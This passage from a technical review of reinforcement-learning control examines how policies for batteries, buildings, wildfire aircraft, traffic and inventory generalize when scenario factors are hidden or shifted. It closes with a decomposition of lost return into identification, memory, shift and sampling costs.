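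The controller receives the current price and 24-hour forecasts of price and load. The main baseline is an MPC controller with the same forecasts. Both count battery wear as a cost of $10 per megawatt-hour passing through the battery. The table shows average profit over two weeks.

| Controller | February and March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | $30.59 | $18.04 |
| MPC with wear cost | $36.77 | $22.94 |
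| MPC without wear cost | −$400.11 | −$685.51 |
| Fixed rule | −$244.98 | −$258.60 |

Most of the decline in the PPO controller's profit between the two periods seems to come from a less profitable market rather than poor generalization. PPO's profit falls by 41 percent, but MPC's also falls by 38 percent, even though MPC makes a new plan from each forecast and has no trained policy to become outdated. PPO earns 83 percent of what MPC earns in the first period and 79 percent in the second, a small change given that PPO's results vary by about $10 between training runs.

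The profits are also tiny. In the second period, the PPO controller moves about 2.2 MWh through the battery in two weeks, less than a quarter of one full charge. Both profitable controllers mostly leave the battery idle. The MPC controller whose objective omits the cost of battery wear trades far more and loses hundreds of dollars, so omitting that cost did much more damage than the change in the market.

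The controllers can observe the price level throughout this comparison. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the quality of the information by replacing the usual forecasts, which use prices from the previous day and week, with a *persistence* forecast, which assumes that the latest price will continue. Over one-week blocks in the pandemic period, PPO's profit fell from about $18 to $8.91, while MPC's fell from $22.74 to $16.71.

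MPC loses 27 percent because it plans with worse forecasts. PPO loses about half. It has the same lack of information, but it also receives a kind of forecast it did not train on, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. As with the grid controllers, a policy trained on the poorer forecasts would help separate them.

### Moving a battery controller to another site

Yin, Tanjavooru and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series*, examined which changes in a site's conditions cause trouble. They used two years of measurements from five industrial sites with solar panels and simulated a 100 kWh battery at each. They trained a neural network to imitate the battery schedule from an optimizer that had data for the entire training year. The network receives the last 72 hours of load and solar output, and one version also receives the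 next day's prices.

This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the policy faces the same problem at a new site. Each score is the policy's savings as a percentage of what perfect foresight over the whole test year would save. At their training sites, the policies score between 62 and 77 percent, while a PPO controller that sees only current conditions scores between 47 and 72 percent. The difference doesn't establish the value of seeing past conditions, because the two controllers were also trained in different ways. Yin and colleagues tried using PPO to train the network that sees past conditions, but training did not converge.

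They then replaced one input at a time, without retraining the policies, using load from another site, solar output from Helsinki, or 2021 prices from Germany. They rescaled each new series to the site's usual range and also tested it at 0.7 and 1.3 times that size. The table compares policies from two training sites.

| Replaced input | Policy trained at site 12 | Policy trained at site 10 |
|---|---|---|
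| Prices | 74 to 75% | 54 to 59% |
| Load | 65 to 74% | 16 to 43% |
| Solar output | 62 to 68% | Down to −8% |

New prices hardly matter. Grid electricity costs 16.6 cents per kWh on average and usually stays within a few cents of that, while the site receives only 8.6 cents for the solar power it sells. Storing surplus solar power for later use therefore saves about 8 cents per kWh, before losses. The battery's most valuable use depends much more on how much sun there is and when the site needs power than on the exact price. At three of the five sites, the network without prices did better than the one with prices. The test also reduced prices by no more than 30 percent, so it provides little evidence about a collapse in the spread like the one in New York.

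The difference between the two policies matters more than the difference between inputs. The policy from site 12 also scores well at all five sites, while the policy from site 10 is unreliable elsewhere. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A battery at site 12 has many profitable opportunities, so the optimizer's schedule contains many different charging and discharging decisions. The battery at site 10 is idle more often, which gives the network fewer examples to learn from.

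These results therefore concern the variety of the training data and the range of observable inputs. The network receives load and solar output directly, and the battery follows the same physical model everywhere. The experiment did not vary the battery's age, capacity or chemistry, which would be the hardest factors for a controller to observe.

### Adapting to another building

Even with good measurements, a controller can't observe every difference between buildings. It can measure current consumption, but not the habits that will determine tomorrow's consumption. *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (Zangato, Osmani and Alizadeh, 2026) studies how quickly a controller for a building's energy storage can learn to manage a new building.

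One study grouped 632 buildings by their consumption patterns, trained on all groups but one, and tested on the remaining group. Its method looks for starting weights from which ordinary PPO training makes rapid progress, rather than a single policy for every building. It trains on three buildings, moves the shared starting weights a little toward the weights that worked for them, then repeats this with three more. The shared weights cover the layers that interpret the inputs and the part that predicts returns. In a new building, the part that chooses actions starts from random weights.

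On unseen buildings, the controller reached a given level of performance after about 70,000 steps, compared with about 250,000 for a controller trained earlier on a single building and about 400,000 for one that started from scratch. Zangato and colleagues describe this as a roughly fourfold reduction. That helps a lot in simulation, but if each step is an hour, 70,000 steps are still eight years of operation. A building manager would therefore need a good simulator of the new building before this kind of adaptation became useful.

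After training, the controller cut electricity costs by 14 percent compared with a standard rule-based controller. A version without the shared layers cut them by 13 percent, so the main benefit of the shared layers was faster learning.

In a further test, the benefit depended on how similar the new buildings were to those in training. The controller learned quickly on the most similar groups and needed more steps on a less similar one. On the two least similar groups, it did worse than a controller that started from scratch.

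Zangato and colleagues describe the differences between their buildings as observable and say that the tasks do not conflict. If so, a single policy could serve all the buildings with enough training. The results for distant groups are consistent with this, because poor starting weights can slow learning even when nothing is hidden. A recurrent controller that infers the task from its history was stable but hardly improved during the tests, so its results also provide no evidence of an important hidden factor. The comparison omits a plain PPO policy trained on all the buildings together, so it cannot show whether adaptation was necessary.

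### When varied training was enough

Ordinary training on varied scenarios worked well in *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The paper's storage plant pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and generates up to 100 MW when it is expensive. One policy, the planner, sells power a day ahead, and a second, the dispatcher, can then deviate from that schedule by up to 10 MW every five minutes.

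As described earlier, adding artificial schedules to the dispatcher's training raised its earnings by $261 a day even on the planner's own schedules, and by $260 a day over all types of schedule. The dispatcher trained with the added schedules also did better than the one trained without them on all seven types that leave it a real choice. If the two were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 128.

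This result is stronger counter-evidence than it first appears, because the dispatcher does not receive the commitments for later hours. Its designers found that it worked better with a reduced set of inputs that omits them. The rest of the day's schedule is therefore a hidden factor that differs greatly among the types, yet mixing the types still helped. A likely reason is that the dispatcher's basic task is similar under all of them, which is to sell a little more when the real-time price is high and a little less when it is low. In Benad and colleagues' terms, the contexts appear to overlap.

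The simulation also left little for a policy with memory to learn. Its prices are artificial, and the gap between the real-time and day-ahead price returns to zero at the start of every hour, so a high price in one hour doesn't help predict the gap in the next. Real markets can have shortages that last all afternoon, and a policy that remembered the last few hours might then have an advantage.

The gain is modest compared with the plant's total income of about $7,600 a day, most of which comes from the planner. In a separate comparison, the learned dispatcher earned only $167 a day more than one that followed the schedule. If both differences applied to the same days, the dispatcher with narrow training would do worse than the one that followed the schedule. Preventing the planner from selling power that the plant could not deliver made a much larger difference, adding $3,313 a day compared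 with only penalizing such sales.

A charging station for electric and hydrogen vehicles presents a related problem, because one learned policy creates the conditions in which another operates. In Yao, Xu and colleagues' *Dual-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Scheduling and Multi-Energy Dispatch* (2026), a scheduler decides which vehicles to serve first. A dispatcher then uses solar panels, a battery, a hydrogen tank and outside supplies to meet the resulting demand.

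The dispatcher receives the current demand, but future demand depends on the scheduler's policy, which the dispatcher cannot see and which changes during training. The same situation can therefore lead to different demand early and late in training, and older records reflect a scheduler policy that is no longer in use. Yao and colleagues first train the two policies separately and then together. During joint training, the dispatcher keeps fewer old records and learns more slowly, which limits the influence of outdated experience. Once both policies are frozen, the scheduler is no longer a source of change.

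The scheduler's design also makes it easier to use at other stations. Its policy only ranks the waiting vehicles, and a fixed procedure assigns each one to the charger or hydrogen pump that can serve it soonest. Adding chargers therefore doesn't change the form of the policy's output, as it would if the policy chose a charger for each vehicle.

In year-long simulations, the combined system had the shortest delays and the lowest energy cost of 11 methods. Yao and colleagues also tested it with different amounts of solar power, different numbers of arriving vehicles, and more or fewer chargers and pumps than in training. The dispatcher observes both solar output and the resulting energy demand, so these tests measure transfer to new operating conditions, not whether the dispatcher can handle an unobserved loss of efficiency in a battery or hydrogen tank.

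## Evidence from fleets, road traffic and inventory

Some policies for dispatching vehicles, crews and stock receive the scenario directly, and others have to estimate it. For example, the dispatcher of a firefighting fleet usually knows which region is burning, but a shop manager who sells out of an item doesn't know how many more customers wanted it.

### Two wildfires and an unseen third

In *Brittle by Design?* (October 2026), Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu trained coordinators for a simulated fleet of ten firefighting aircraft. Every ten minutes, the coordinator gives each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas or building a line of suppressant around the fire. The aircraft then picks its own target according to that tactic. An episode ends when the fleet contains the fire, the fire leaves the mapped region, or 24 hours pass.

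The score measures mission effectiveness. It equals 1 minus the average of four kinds of damage (burnt area, cost, emissions and casualties), each as a share of its worst possible value. If the fire escapes, a further 1 is subtracted. A contained fire with average damage of 4 percent therefore scores 0.96, and an escaped fire with 15 percent scores −0.15.

One training scenario, Palisades, replicates the January 2025 wildfire in coastal California. The other, Pyrenees, is a hypothetical fire near a small mountain town. Each fire starts at a random point within an area of 4 km². Palisades is much easier, since random tactics contain 88 percent of its fires but only 5.5 percent of those in Pyrenees.

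Çetinkaya and colleagues used PPO to train one coordinator on Palisades, one on Pyrenees and one on both, with 150,000 episodes each. The coordinator trained on both spent about 66,000 episodes in Palisades and 84,000 in Pyrenees. They then froze the policies and ran each on 1,000 fires per scenario, including a third scenario, the Greek island of Salamis, which none had trained on. The table gives mean mission effectiveness.

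| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained on both Pyrenees and Palisades had the highest mean in every scenario. It led each specialist by only about 0.001 on the scenario that specialist was trained on, which is well within chance, so it tied with them after training for about half as many episodes on each scenario. The Pyrenees specialist transferred well to both other scenarios. The Palisades specialist did no better than random tactics in Pyrenees and scored below them on Salamis.

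These results contradict any general claim that training on mixed scenarios fails. The joint coordinator never did worse than a specialist, and it did best on an unfamiliar island, so mixing does not always force a compromise that hurts performance.

This result does not contradict the argument about hidden factors, because the coordinator could observe the scenario. Its 69 inputs include a scenario label, the temperature, humidity and wind, and the fire's distance from towns, water and flammable vegetation. Çetinkaya and colleagues model the task as an ordinary MDP, which is reasonable for the differences between Palisades and Pyrenees. The label could not help on Salamis, since no coordinator had trained with that island's label. The joint coordinator's success there must therefore come from its other inputs.

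The study also assumes perfect real-time information and aircraft that always follow orders, whereas real coordinators deal with smoke and delayed reports. Even in the simulation, the inputs omit each aircraft's suppressant load and remaining fuel or battery charge. These hidden quantities still follow the same rules in every scenario.

### Why the harder fire taught more

Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades is so forgiving that training there puts little pressure on a coordinator to learn good tactics. The containment rates only partly support this, because training raised the share of contained fires by about 10 percentage points in both scenarios, from 88 to 98 percent in Palisades and from 5.5 to 15.5 percent in Pyrenees. Alternatively, the tactics that work in Pyrenees may also work in Palisades, but not the reverse. The Pyrenees specialist lost only 0.029 in Palisades, so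 the two scenarios nearly overlap in Benad and colleagues' sense.

The joint coordinator leads the Pyrenees specialist by 0.039 on Salamis, but this lead is less certain than the failure of the Palisades specialist. The comparison uses one trained network of each kind, and Çetinkaya and colleagues report no significance test for Salamis.

Training order mattered about as much. A coordinator trained on 75,000 episodes in Palisades and then 75,000 in Pyrenees scored 0.941 in Palisades and −0.006 in Pyrenees, below the joint coordinator in both. Its Palisades score was nearly the same as that of the specialist that had never trained there, which suggests that it forgot most of what it had learned in the first half of training.

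In a further test, too little variety in training hurt performance within a single scenario. A coordinator trained on a single starting point in Pyrenees scored 0.927 on that fire. When the starting point varied, it scored −0.069, while the coordinator trained on varied fires scored 0.017. The starting point is among the inputs, so it was not hidden.

The joint coordinator's Palisades score fell from 0.973 to 0.380 when the weather was hotter, drier and windier than in training. The score for random tactics fell even further, from 0.860 to 0.116. Random tactics are not learned, so a mismatch with the training weather can't explain their drop. The coordinator's drop therefore mainly reflects harder fires, much as the battery traders' lower profits in 2020 reflected a poorer market.

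### A shared driving policy that had the context and still failed

Mixed training can also fail when the policy receives the scenario as input. In *Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems*, Jayawardana, Li and colleagues (2025) trained self-driving cars to reduce emissions at traffic lights. A car that glides toward a red light avoids idling, and the human drivers behind it must slow down too. The simulations cover nearly 5,000 traffic scenarios at intersections in Dallas–Fort Worth, Atlanta and Salt Lake City.

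They model the task as a contextual MDP, with one context for each traffic scenario. A car observes its own position and speed, those of nearby vehicles, and the time until the light changes. It also receives much of the context, including the signal's full schedule, the speed limit, the road's length and slope, and the vehicle type. The listed inputs omit some factors that vary, such as air temperature and the rate at which cars arrive.

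The general objective is to choose a set Π of at most k policies that maximizes

E_c[max over π in Π of J_c(π)],

where each scenario uses whichever policy in the set suits it best. With one policy per scenario, this gives a full set of specialists. With k = 1, it is the average return that domain randomization maximizes. Jayawardana and colleagues choose k = 1 for each city, because several policies would be harder to maintain on a car's limited computer.

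Their method starts from five simple controllers. One follows the car ahead as a human driver would, and another, GLOSA, recommends a speed based on the signal's timing. The other three accelerate gently, brake gently or hold the current speed. The network picks one controller at each step and adds a correction, so the acceleration is

a = Σ_k g_k(s, c) · π_k(s) + f(s, c),

where g_k is 1 for the chosen controller and 0 for the others, and f is the correction. If the network chooses gentle braking at −0.1 m/s² and adds −0.3, the car brakes at 0.4 m/s².

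The table shows the reduction in emissions compared with simulated human driving, when 30 or 100 percent of the cars are self-driving.

| Method | Dallas, 30% / 100% | Atlanta, 30% / 100% | Salt Lake City, 30% / 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOSA alone | 0.8 / 1.3 | 1.6 / 3.7 | 1.0 / 1.5 |
| One shared policy, no starting controllers | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 2.3 |
| GLOSA plus a correction | 1.9 / 1.3 | 1.4 / 2.6 | 1.4 / 1.5 |
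| Gentle acceleration plus a correction | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 8.7 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Five controllers plus a correction | 5.9 / 10.0 | 6.4 / 14.4 | 6.3 / 10.3 |

The method with five controllers beats the shared policy by 6 to 14 percentage points, and the best alternative in each column by 4 to 9 points. The shared policy barely improves on human driving in five of the six settings.

The shared policy receives the same context, so a hidden factor cannot explain this gap. The difference must come from training or network size, as in Loussouarn and colleagues' coverage task. The results for gentle acceleration with a correction also suggest unreliable training, because the same design is the second-best method in one setting and nearly useless in the other five.

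Jayawardana and colleagues found that the network mostly chose gentle acceleration early in training, then shifted toward braking and holding speed. They suggest that the starting controllers let the network learn to drive before it learns to save fuel. The reported scores do not separate new scenarios from training ones, and each city has its own policy. The results therefore show that the method can learn from varied traffic in three cities, but they do not show that a policy trained on Dallas traffic would work in Atlanta.

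### Train, then estimate and decide

In inventory control, the important hidden factor is often the demand for a product. *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management* (Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues, 2024) studies a shop that places an order in each period and receives it after a delay called the lead time. The shop pays 1 for each unit left over at the end of a period and a penalty for each sale it loses. If the penalty is 9 and the shop has 10 units in stock, demand for 7 units costs it 3 and demand for 12 units costs it 18.

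A policy that ignored which product it was ordering would do badly. If orders take eight periods to arrive, stock and outstanding orders together must cover nine periods of demand. That is about 108 units for a product that sells 12 per period and 18 for one that sells 2. Keeping the total at 108 for both would leave about 90 surplus units of the slower product.

The method has three steps:

1. **Train.** The simulator draws a penalty between 2 and 100, an average demand between 2 and 12, and a lead time of up to 10 periods. Demand can follow a cycle of up to seven periods, and lead times can be random. The network receives these parameters along with the current stock and outstanding orders. For each sampled situation, the algorithm simulates up to 16 promising order sizes and trains the network to choose the best one.
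2. **Estimate.** In operation, a statistical procedure estimates the distributions of demand and lead times from the shop's records. The shop already knows its costs.
3. **Decide.** The network receives the latest estimates in place of the true parameters and outputs an order. Its weights stay frozen.

The second step must handle missing data, because a shop that sells out records its sales but not the demand it couldn't meet. Suppose that over ten days, demand is 3 on four days and 6 on three days, and the shop sells out of its 4 units on the other three. Average sales are 4.2. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, treats the sold-out days as days with demand of at least 4. It moves their share of the probability to the higher demand seen on other days. The estimated demand is therefore 3 with probability 0.4 and 6 with probability 0.6,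 for an average of 4.8.

Before any data arrive, the network receives the highest average demand and the longest lead time in the training range. After that, it treats each estimate as exact. It never orders extra stock just to learn how much it could have sold.

### What the estimates cost

Temizöz and colleagues first gave the policy the true parameters and compared it with a standard rule that restores stock to a fixed level but caps the size of each order. They tuned the level and the cap separately for each product. The learned policy's costs were 0.5 to 0.9 percent lower with steady demand and fixed lead times, about 4 percent lower with cyclical demand, and 1.3 percent lower with random lead times.

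They also trained separate networks for 35 products. The shared policy cost only 0.2 percent more on average, so training on many products did almost no harm when the policy had information about which product it was managing. The shared policy took about 16 hours to train, compared with 6 hours for all 35 separate networks. At those rates, sharing saves computing time when a company has more than about 90 products, or when the estimates change often enough to require retraining.

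The next table shows how much the same policy loses when it uses estimated parameters instead of true ones. The loss is a percentage of profit, or a percentage increase in cost where only lead times are unknown. The rows cover different sets of products.

| Unknown | First 200 periods | First 500 | First 1,000 | First 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand, penalty of 9 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
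| Steady demand, penalty of 99 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cyclical demand | 4.1–5.0 | 1.9–2.4 | 1.1–1.4 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Random lead times | 1.4–2.0 | 0.7–1.0 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.2 |
| Demand and random lead times | 2–3 | 0.9–1.4 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.3–0.6 |

Most of the loss comes early. In the first row, the loss is 7.3 percent of profit over 200 periods, or about 15 periods' profit, and 1.1 percent over 2,000 periods, or about 22 periods' profit, so two-thirds of it occurs in the first 200 periods. For a shop that orders daily, 200 periods is more than half a year, which may be longer than a fashion item stays on sale.

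The policy also did well against six algorithms that learn a product's ordering rule while selling it. With average demand of 10, a lead time of seven periods and revenue of 5 per sale, it earned 39.9 per period over the first 200 periods, compared with 36.7 for the best of the six. It did worse than they did in a few cases with highly variable demand and a lead time of one period.

Temizöz and colleagues also give a bound on the cost of estimation error. They define the distance d between two sets of parameters as the largest difference they make to a single step, counting both the immediate cost and the probabilities of the next state. If p is the true set and p̂ₜ the estimate in period t, the average cost per period changes by at most

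(1/T) · Σₜ (1 + (T − t)/2) · d(p, p̂ₜ).

Early errors have more weight because they can affect more later periods. If the error never shrinks, the bound over 200 periods is about 51 times d, far too loose to be useful. If the system's dependence on its past fades quickly enough, the weights stop growing with T and the bound approaches zero as the estimates improve.

However, the proof has a gap because it compares the costs of the same actions under two sets of parameters, while a wrong estimate also changes the action. A network might order 0 units for one estimate and 10 for an almost identical one, and then d would be tiny but the difference in cost would be large. If the policy is optimal for whatever parameters it receives, the argument can be repaired for a fixed estimate, and the loss is at most twice the bound.

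Better estimates do not solve the problem outside the training range. Even with the true parameters, the policy cost 6.9 percent more than the tuned rule when average demand was 20, well above the training limit of 12. Widening the training range to 25 usually made the policy slightly worse on the original products, and with random lead times in which later orders could overtake earlier ones, it went from 1.3 percent better than the tuned rule to 1.5 percent worse.

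The estimator would also adapt slowly to changing demand, because it gives old and new sales equal weight. If average demand rises from 5 to 10 after 1,000 periods, the estimated average is only about 5.5 after another 100. Temizöz and colleagues leave estimators for changing demand to later work.

### Couriers, ride-hailing and job shops

Researchers tested dispatch policies on altered scenarios well before these studies. In *Can Sophisticated Dispatching Strategy Acquired by Reinforcement Learning?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for couriers who collect parcels from Alibaba's online sellers. Each courier's inputs cover the surrounding 9 by 9 km and show the number of couriers, the number and value of requests, and the distance to each square kilometer. The best version also receives a route planner's estimate of the profit from each possible action. None of these inputs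 shows where later requests will appear.

The policy was trained on artificial days in which the same areas were always busy. The table shows the share of the total request value that the couriers collected, first on new days of the same kind and then under three changes. The baseline rule matches couriers to areas by expected immediate profit.

| Test | Learned policy | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
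| New days, same conditions | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| Pickup windows of 20 minutes instead of 60 | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Half of the requests known in advance instead of a tenth | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| Busy areas in new places | 82.7% | 80.7% |

Shorter pickup windows made the task harder but left the policy's lead unchanged at 3.7 percentage points. Moving the busy areas cut the lead to 2.0 points. It also cut the lead of the version without the planner's forecasts from 2.2 points to 0.7. The learned policy had probably been sending couriers to places where requests usually appeared later, which helps only if those places stay the same. In a separate test with real data from Hangzhou, Chen and colleagues trained on 30 days and tested on the next 30. The policy collected 79.2 percent of the value in both periods, compared with 75.9 percent for the matching rule in the test period.

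Ride-hailing raises the same problem on a larger scale. *RideSkill* (2026) describes a common approach that learns the value of having a vehicle in each situation, then uses those values to match vehicles with passengers. The matching step works in any city, but the learned values may reflect one city's demand. *RideSkill* aims to use a single frozen system that adapts to new conditions without retraining. *GenMatch* (2026) evaluates its dispatcher in five cities where DiDi operates, with 1,700 to 13,800 completed orders a day, and builds a separate simulator for each. Good results in several cities are evidence of transfer only if the policy was not trained on the city where it is tested.

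Job-shop scheduling is at the other extreme, because the state can include everything that affects the outcome. A factory has to process a set of jobs, each a fixed sequence of operations on particular machines, and finish the last one as early as possible. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) treats the processing times as known and the outcome of each action as certain. A new workload can therefore be unfamiliar to the policy, but it has no hidden factors.

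The network scores each available pair of operation and machine, so the same policy can handle workloads of different sizes. The policy learns from recorded schedules without further simulation. The reward for each choice is minus the delay it adds to the projected finishing time. If the projection starts at 40 hours and the last job finishes after 55, the rewards add up to −15, regardless of how the delays are spread across the choices.

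The policy learned well from as few as 10 to 25 workloads, and schedules made by random choices were better training data than those from stronger methods. Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute this to the random schedules covering the results of many more choices. Varied data was also more useful than examples of good behavior alone in the pumped-storage plant.

The studies differ in how much of the scenario their policies could see:

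| Task | Visible to the policy | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | Scenario label, weather, fire and surroundings | Aircraft fuel, charge and load |
| Driving at traffic lights | Signal schedule, road, vehicle type, nearby traffic | Air temperature and arrival rate |
| Inventory | Costs, stock, outstanding orders, estimated demand and lead times | True demand and lead-time distributions, where unknown |
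| Courier dispatch | Nearby couriers and current requests | Where later requests will appear |
| Job-shop scheduling | Remaining operations, machines and processing times | Nothing that affects the result |

Only the inventory study keeps the policy fixed and varies the scenario information it receives. The comparison measures the loss in performance from having to estimate demand, which is smaller than the loss from ignoring it. To measure the loss from ignoring demand, Temizöz and colleagues would have had to train another policy without the demand parameters and run it on the same products.

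## Measuring how much a hidden factor costs

A hidden factor, too few training scenarios and a shift in conditions can each lower a policy's return in deployment, and the return alone does not show which of them caused the loss. Each problem needs a different remedy, so it helps to know how much of the loss comes from each.

### Four parts of a shortfall

Suppose a designer draws n training scenarios from a distribution P, while deployment draws scenarios from a distribution Q. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π in deployment. The comparison involves five policies:

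- π_aware, π_hist and π_mem are the best context-aware, history-based and memoryless policies for Q.
- π_P is the best memoryless policy for P.
- π_n is the memoryless policy that came out of training on the n scenarios.

The shortfall of π_n then splits into four parts:

J(π_aware) − J(π_n) = [J(π_aware) − J(π_hist)] + [J(π_hist) − J(π_mem)] + [J(π_mem) − J(π_P)] + [J(π_P) − J(π_n)].

The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. From left to right, the brackets are the *identification cost* of having to find out the context, the *memory cost* of not using past observations, the *shift loss* from training on the wrong distribution, and the *sampling loss* from training on too few scenarios. Only the sampling loss can be negative. This can happen when a small training set happens to suit the deployment scenarios.

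In the ten-step example with scenarios A and B equally likely, the best return is 10 for a policy that is told the scenario, 9 for a policy with memory that isn't told, and 2 for a memoryless policy. The identification cost is therefore 1 and the memory cost is 7. If A has probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in deployment, the best returns in deployment are 10, 9.8 and 8, in the same order, but the trained memoryless policy earns −8. Its shortfall of 18 from the best return of 10 consists of an identification cost of 0.2, a memory cost of 1.8 and a shift loss of 16.

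To calculate the sampling loss, suppose A and B are equally likely under both distributions, but the designer draws only five training scenarios. If four or five of them are A, the best memoryless policy for that training set always takes action 1, which earns 0 in deployment instead of 2. The chance of drawing at least four of the same scenario, whether A or B, is 12/32, so the expected sampling loss is 0.75. With 50 training scenarios, it falls to about 0.24.

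Fixing one part of the loss can change another. After the odds reverse, a policy with memory earns 8.2 if it still starts with action 1 and 9.8 if it starts with action 2, so the shift loss is 1.6, down from 16 without memory. Adding memory therefore gains 16.2 points in deployment, nine times the memory cost.

### Longer episodes and uneven odds

Suppose an episode lasts T ≥ 2 steps and scenario A has probability p ≥ 1/2. A policy with memory tries action 1 first and loses two points if the scenario is B, so the identification cost is 2(1 − p). The best memoryless policy earns T times the larger of 0.2 and 2p − 1.

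| Steps | Probability of A | Identification cost | Memory cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 79 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

One test is enough to identify the model however long the episode lasts, so only the loss from lacking memory grows with T. Su and Petrik prove that this loss can grow with T even if the memoryless policy knows the time step. In their example, the policy chooses on every other step between an action that gives a reward of 2 under both models and one that gives 0 under the first model and 3 under the second. If the models are equally likely, the best memoryless policy takes the certain 2, which is on average half a point less per choice than taking the better action for each model.

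With the noisy payments used earlier, one test is no longer enough. The identification cost over ten steps rises to 1.6, and the memory cost falls to 2.4 because memory is less useful.

Operations researchers use two related measures. *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021) defines the *expected value of perfect information* as the expected gain from knowing the true model. The policies in the paper use only the state and the time step, so this value combines the identification and memory costs. The *value of the stochastic solution* compares the best such policy with the one obtained by averaging all the models into a single MDP.

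The value of the stochastic solution can be 0 even when perfect information would help. In the ten-step example with equal odds, the averaged MDP also leads to the safe policy, so the value of the stochastic solution is 0, while the value of perfect information is 8. A designer who found that averaging the models did no harm might wrongly conclude that the hidden factor was also harmless.

*Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports that the value of perfect information averaged 7.9 percent across several horizons and levels of parameter variation. With the smallest variation, the value stayed near 2 percent for horizons from 5 to 30 steps. At the shortest horizon, increasing the variation from the smallest level to a medium one raised the value from 1.7 to 5.6 percent.

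### Estimating the parts with trained networks

For realistic problems nobody knows the best policies, so the designer has to use trained networks instead. If the simulator can produce scenarios like those in deployment, the designer can train the three kinds of policy on many such scenarios and another memoryless policy on many scenarios from the original distribution, then compare all four with the original policy.

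The game Battleship illustrates the first two comparisons. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions, in which the player sees only whether the last shot hit, a record of all earlier shots, or the ships themselves. The identification cost is the difference in performance between seeing the ships and having the record. The memory cost is the difference between having the record and seeing only the last result. Even a player with a complete record has to search for the ships, so perfect memory cannot remove the identification cost.

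Tao and colleagues call a task *memory improvable* if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other things being equal. Several robot tasks don't meet this definition. In these tasks, recurrent policies that received only positions beat memoryless policies that received the full state, so the recurrent network must have done more than supply missing information. Wider networks also raised scores, as did running more copies of a maze in parallel with the same total number of steps.

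Such training effects can produce negative cost estimates, which are impossible. In the non-overlapping environments of the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, the better of Benad and colleagues' two context-aware methods scored 0.77 and their best history-based method scored 0.80, giving an identification cost of −0.03. In an HIV treatment problem, the best history-based algorithm that Su and Petrik tested earned 39,626 and their memoryless policy earned 42,566, which would make the memory cost −2,940.

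A policy with more information can always ignore it, so the best return found with less information is a lower limit on what a policy with more could achieve. A negative estimate therefore means the better-informed policy was poorly trained. Overestimates are harder to notice. For the point mass with reversed controls, the best history-based policy scores 61 points more than domain randomization. But a memoryless policy that mastered only one wiring would score about 39, which reduces the estimated loss due to lack of memory from 61 points to 39.

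One way to match the networks is to use the same recurrent design for all three policies. The context-aware policy receives the context as an extra input, and the other two receive zeros in its place. For the memoryless policy, the designer also erases the memory, previous action and previous reward before every step. Tao and colleagues recommend fixing general settings, such as network width, and tuning each algorithm's own settings, such as the learning rate. Tuning matters because, as Biedenkapp notes, adding the context as an input can require very different training settings.

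All versions should also have the same training budget. If doubling the budget changes the gap between two policies, part of that gap still comes from training. Training one policy per scenario, as described earlier, is another check on this.

Changing an input to a frozen policy, as in the power grid comparison of forecast and true load, takes less compute but gives only a rough estimate.

### Do past transitions improve the forecast?

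A designer can check for a hidden factor before training so many policies. If nothing is hidden, a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action should not become more accurate when it is also given past transitions.

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) scores how much earlier steps help predict the next observation. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear regressions then predict the forest's errors, one from the same inputs and the other from those inputs plus two earlier steps. The score is the share of the remaining squared error that the earlier steps remove.

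In a pole-balancing task with the velocities hidden, the score was 0.42. A memoryless policy kept the pole up for 43 steps on average, while a policy that also received the two previous observations reached the maximum of 500. With the velocities visible, the score was 0 and both policies reached 500. But the score depended heavily on which policy had gathered the records. When a random policy gathered them instead of a trained one, the score was only 0.002, even with the velocities hidden.

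A low score is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Mysore also added sensor noise that persisted from step to step. Making the noise more persistent raised the score in 7 of 16 combinations of task and algorithm but lowered it in 8, apparently because the forest had already fitted the noise.

A test for hidden factors also needs a model that can multiply its inputs, as the reversed motor shows. With random pushes of +1 and −1, the last movement multiplied by the last push gives the wiring, and multiplying that by the current push predicts the next movement exactly. But no single item from the past is correlated with the next movement, so a linear regression scores 0.

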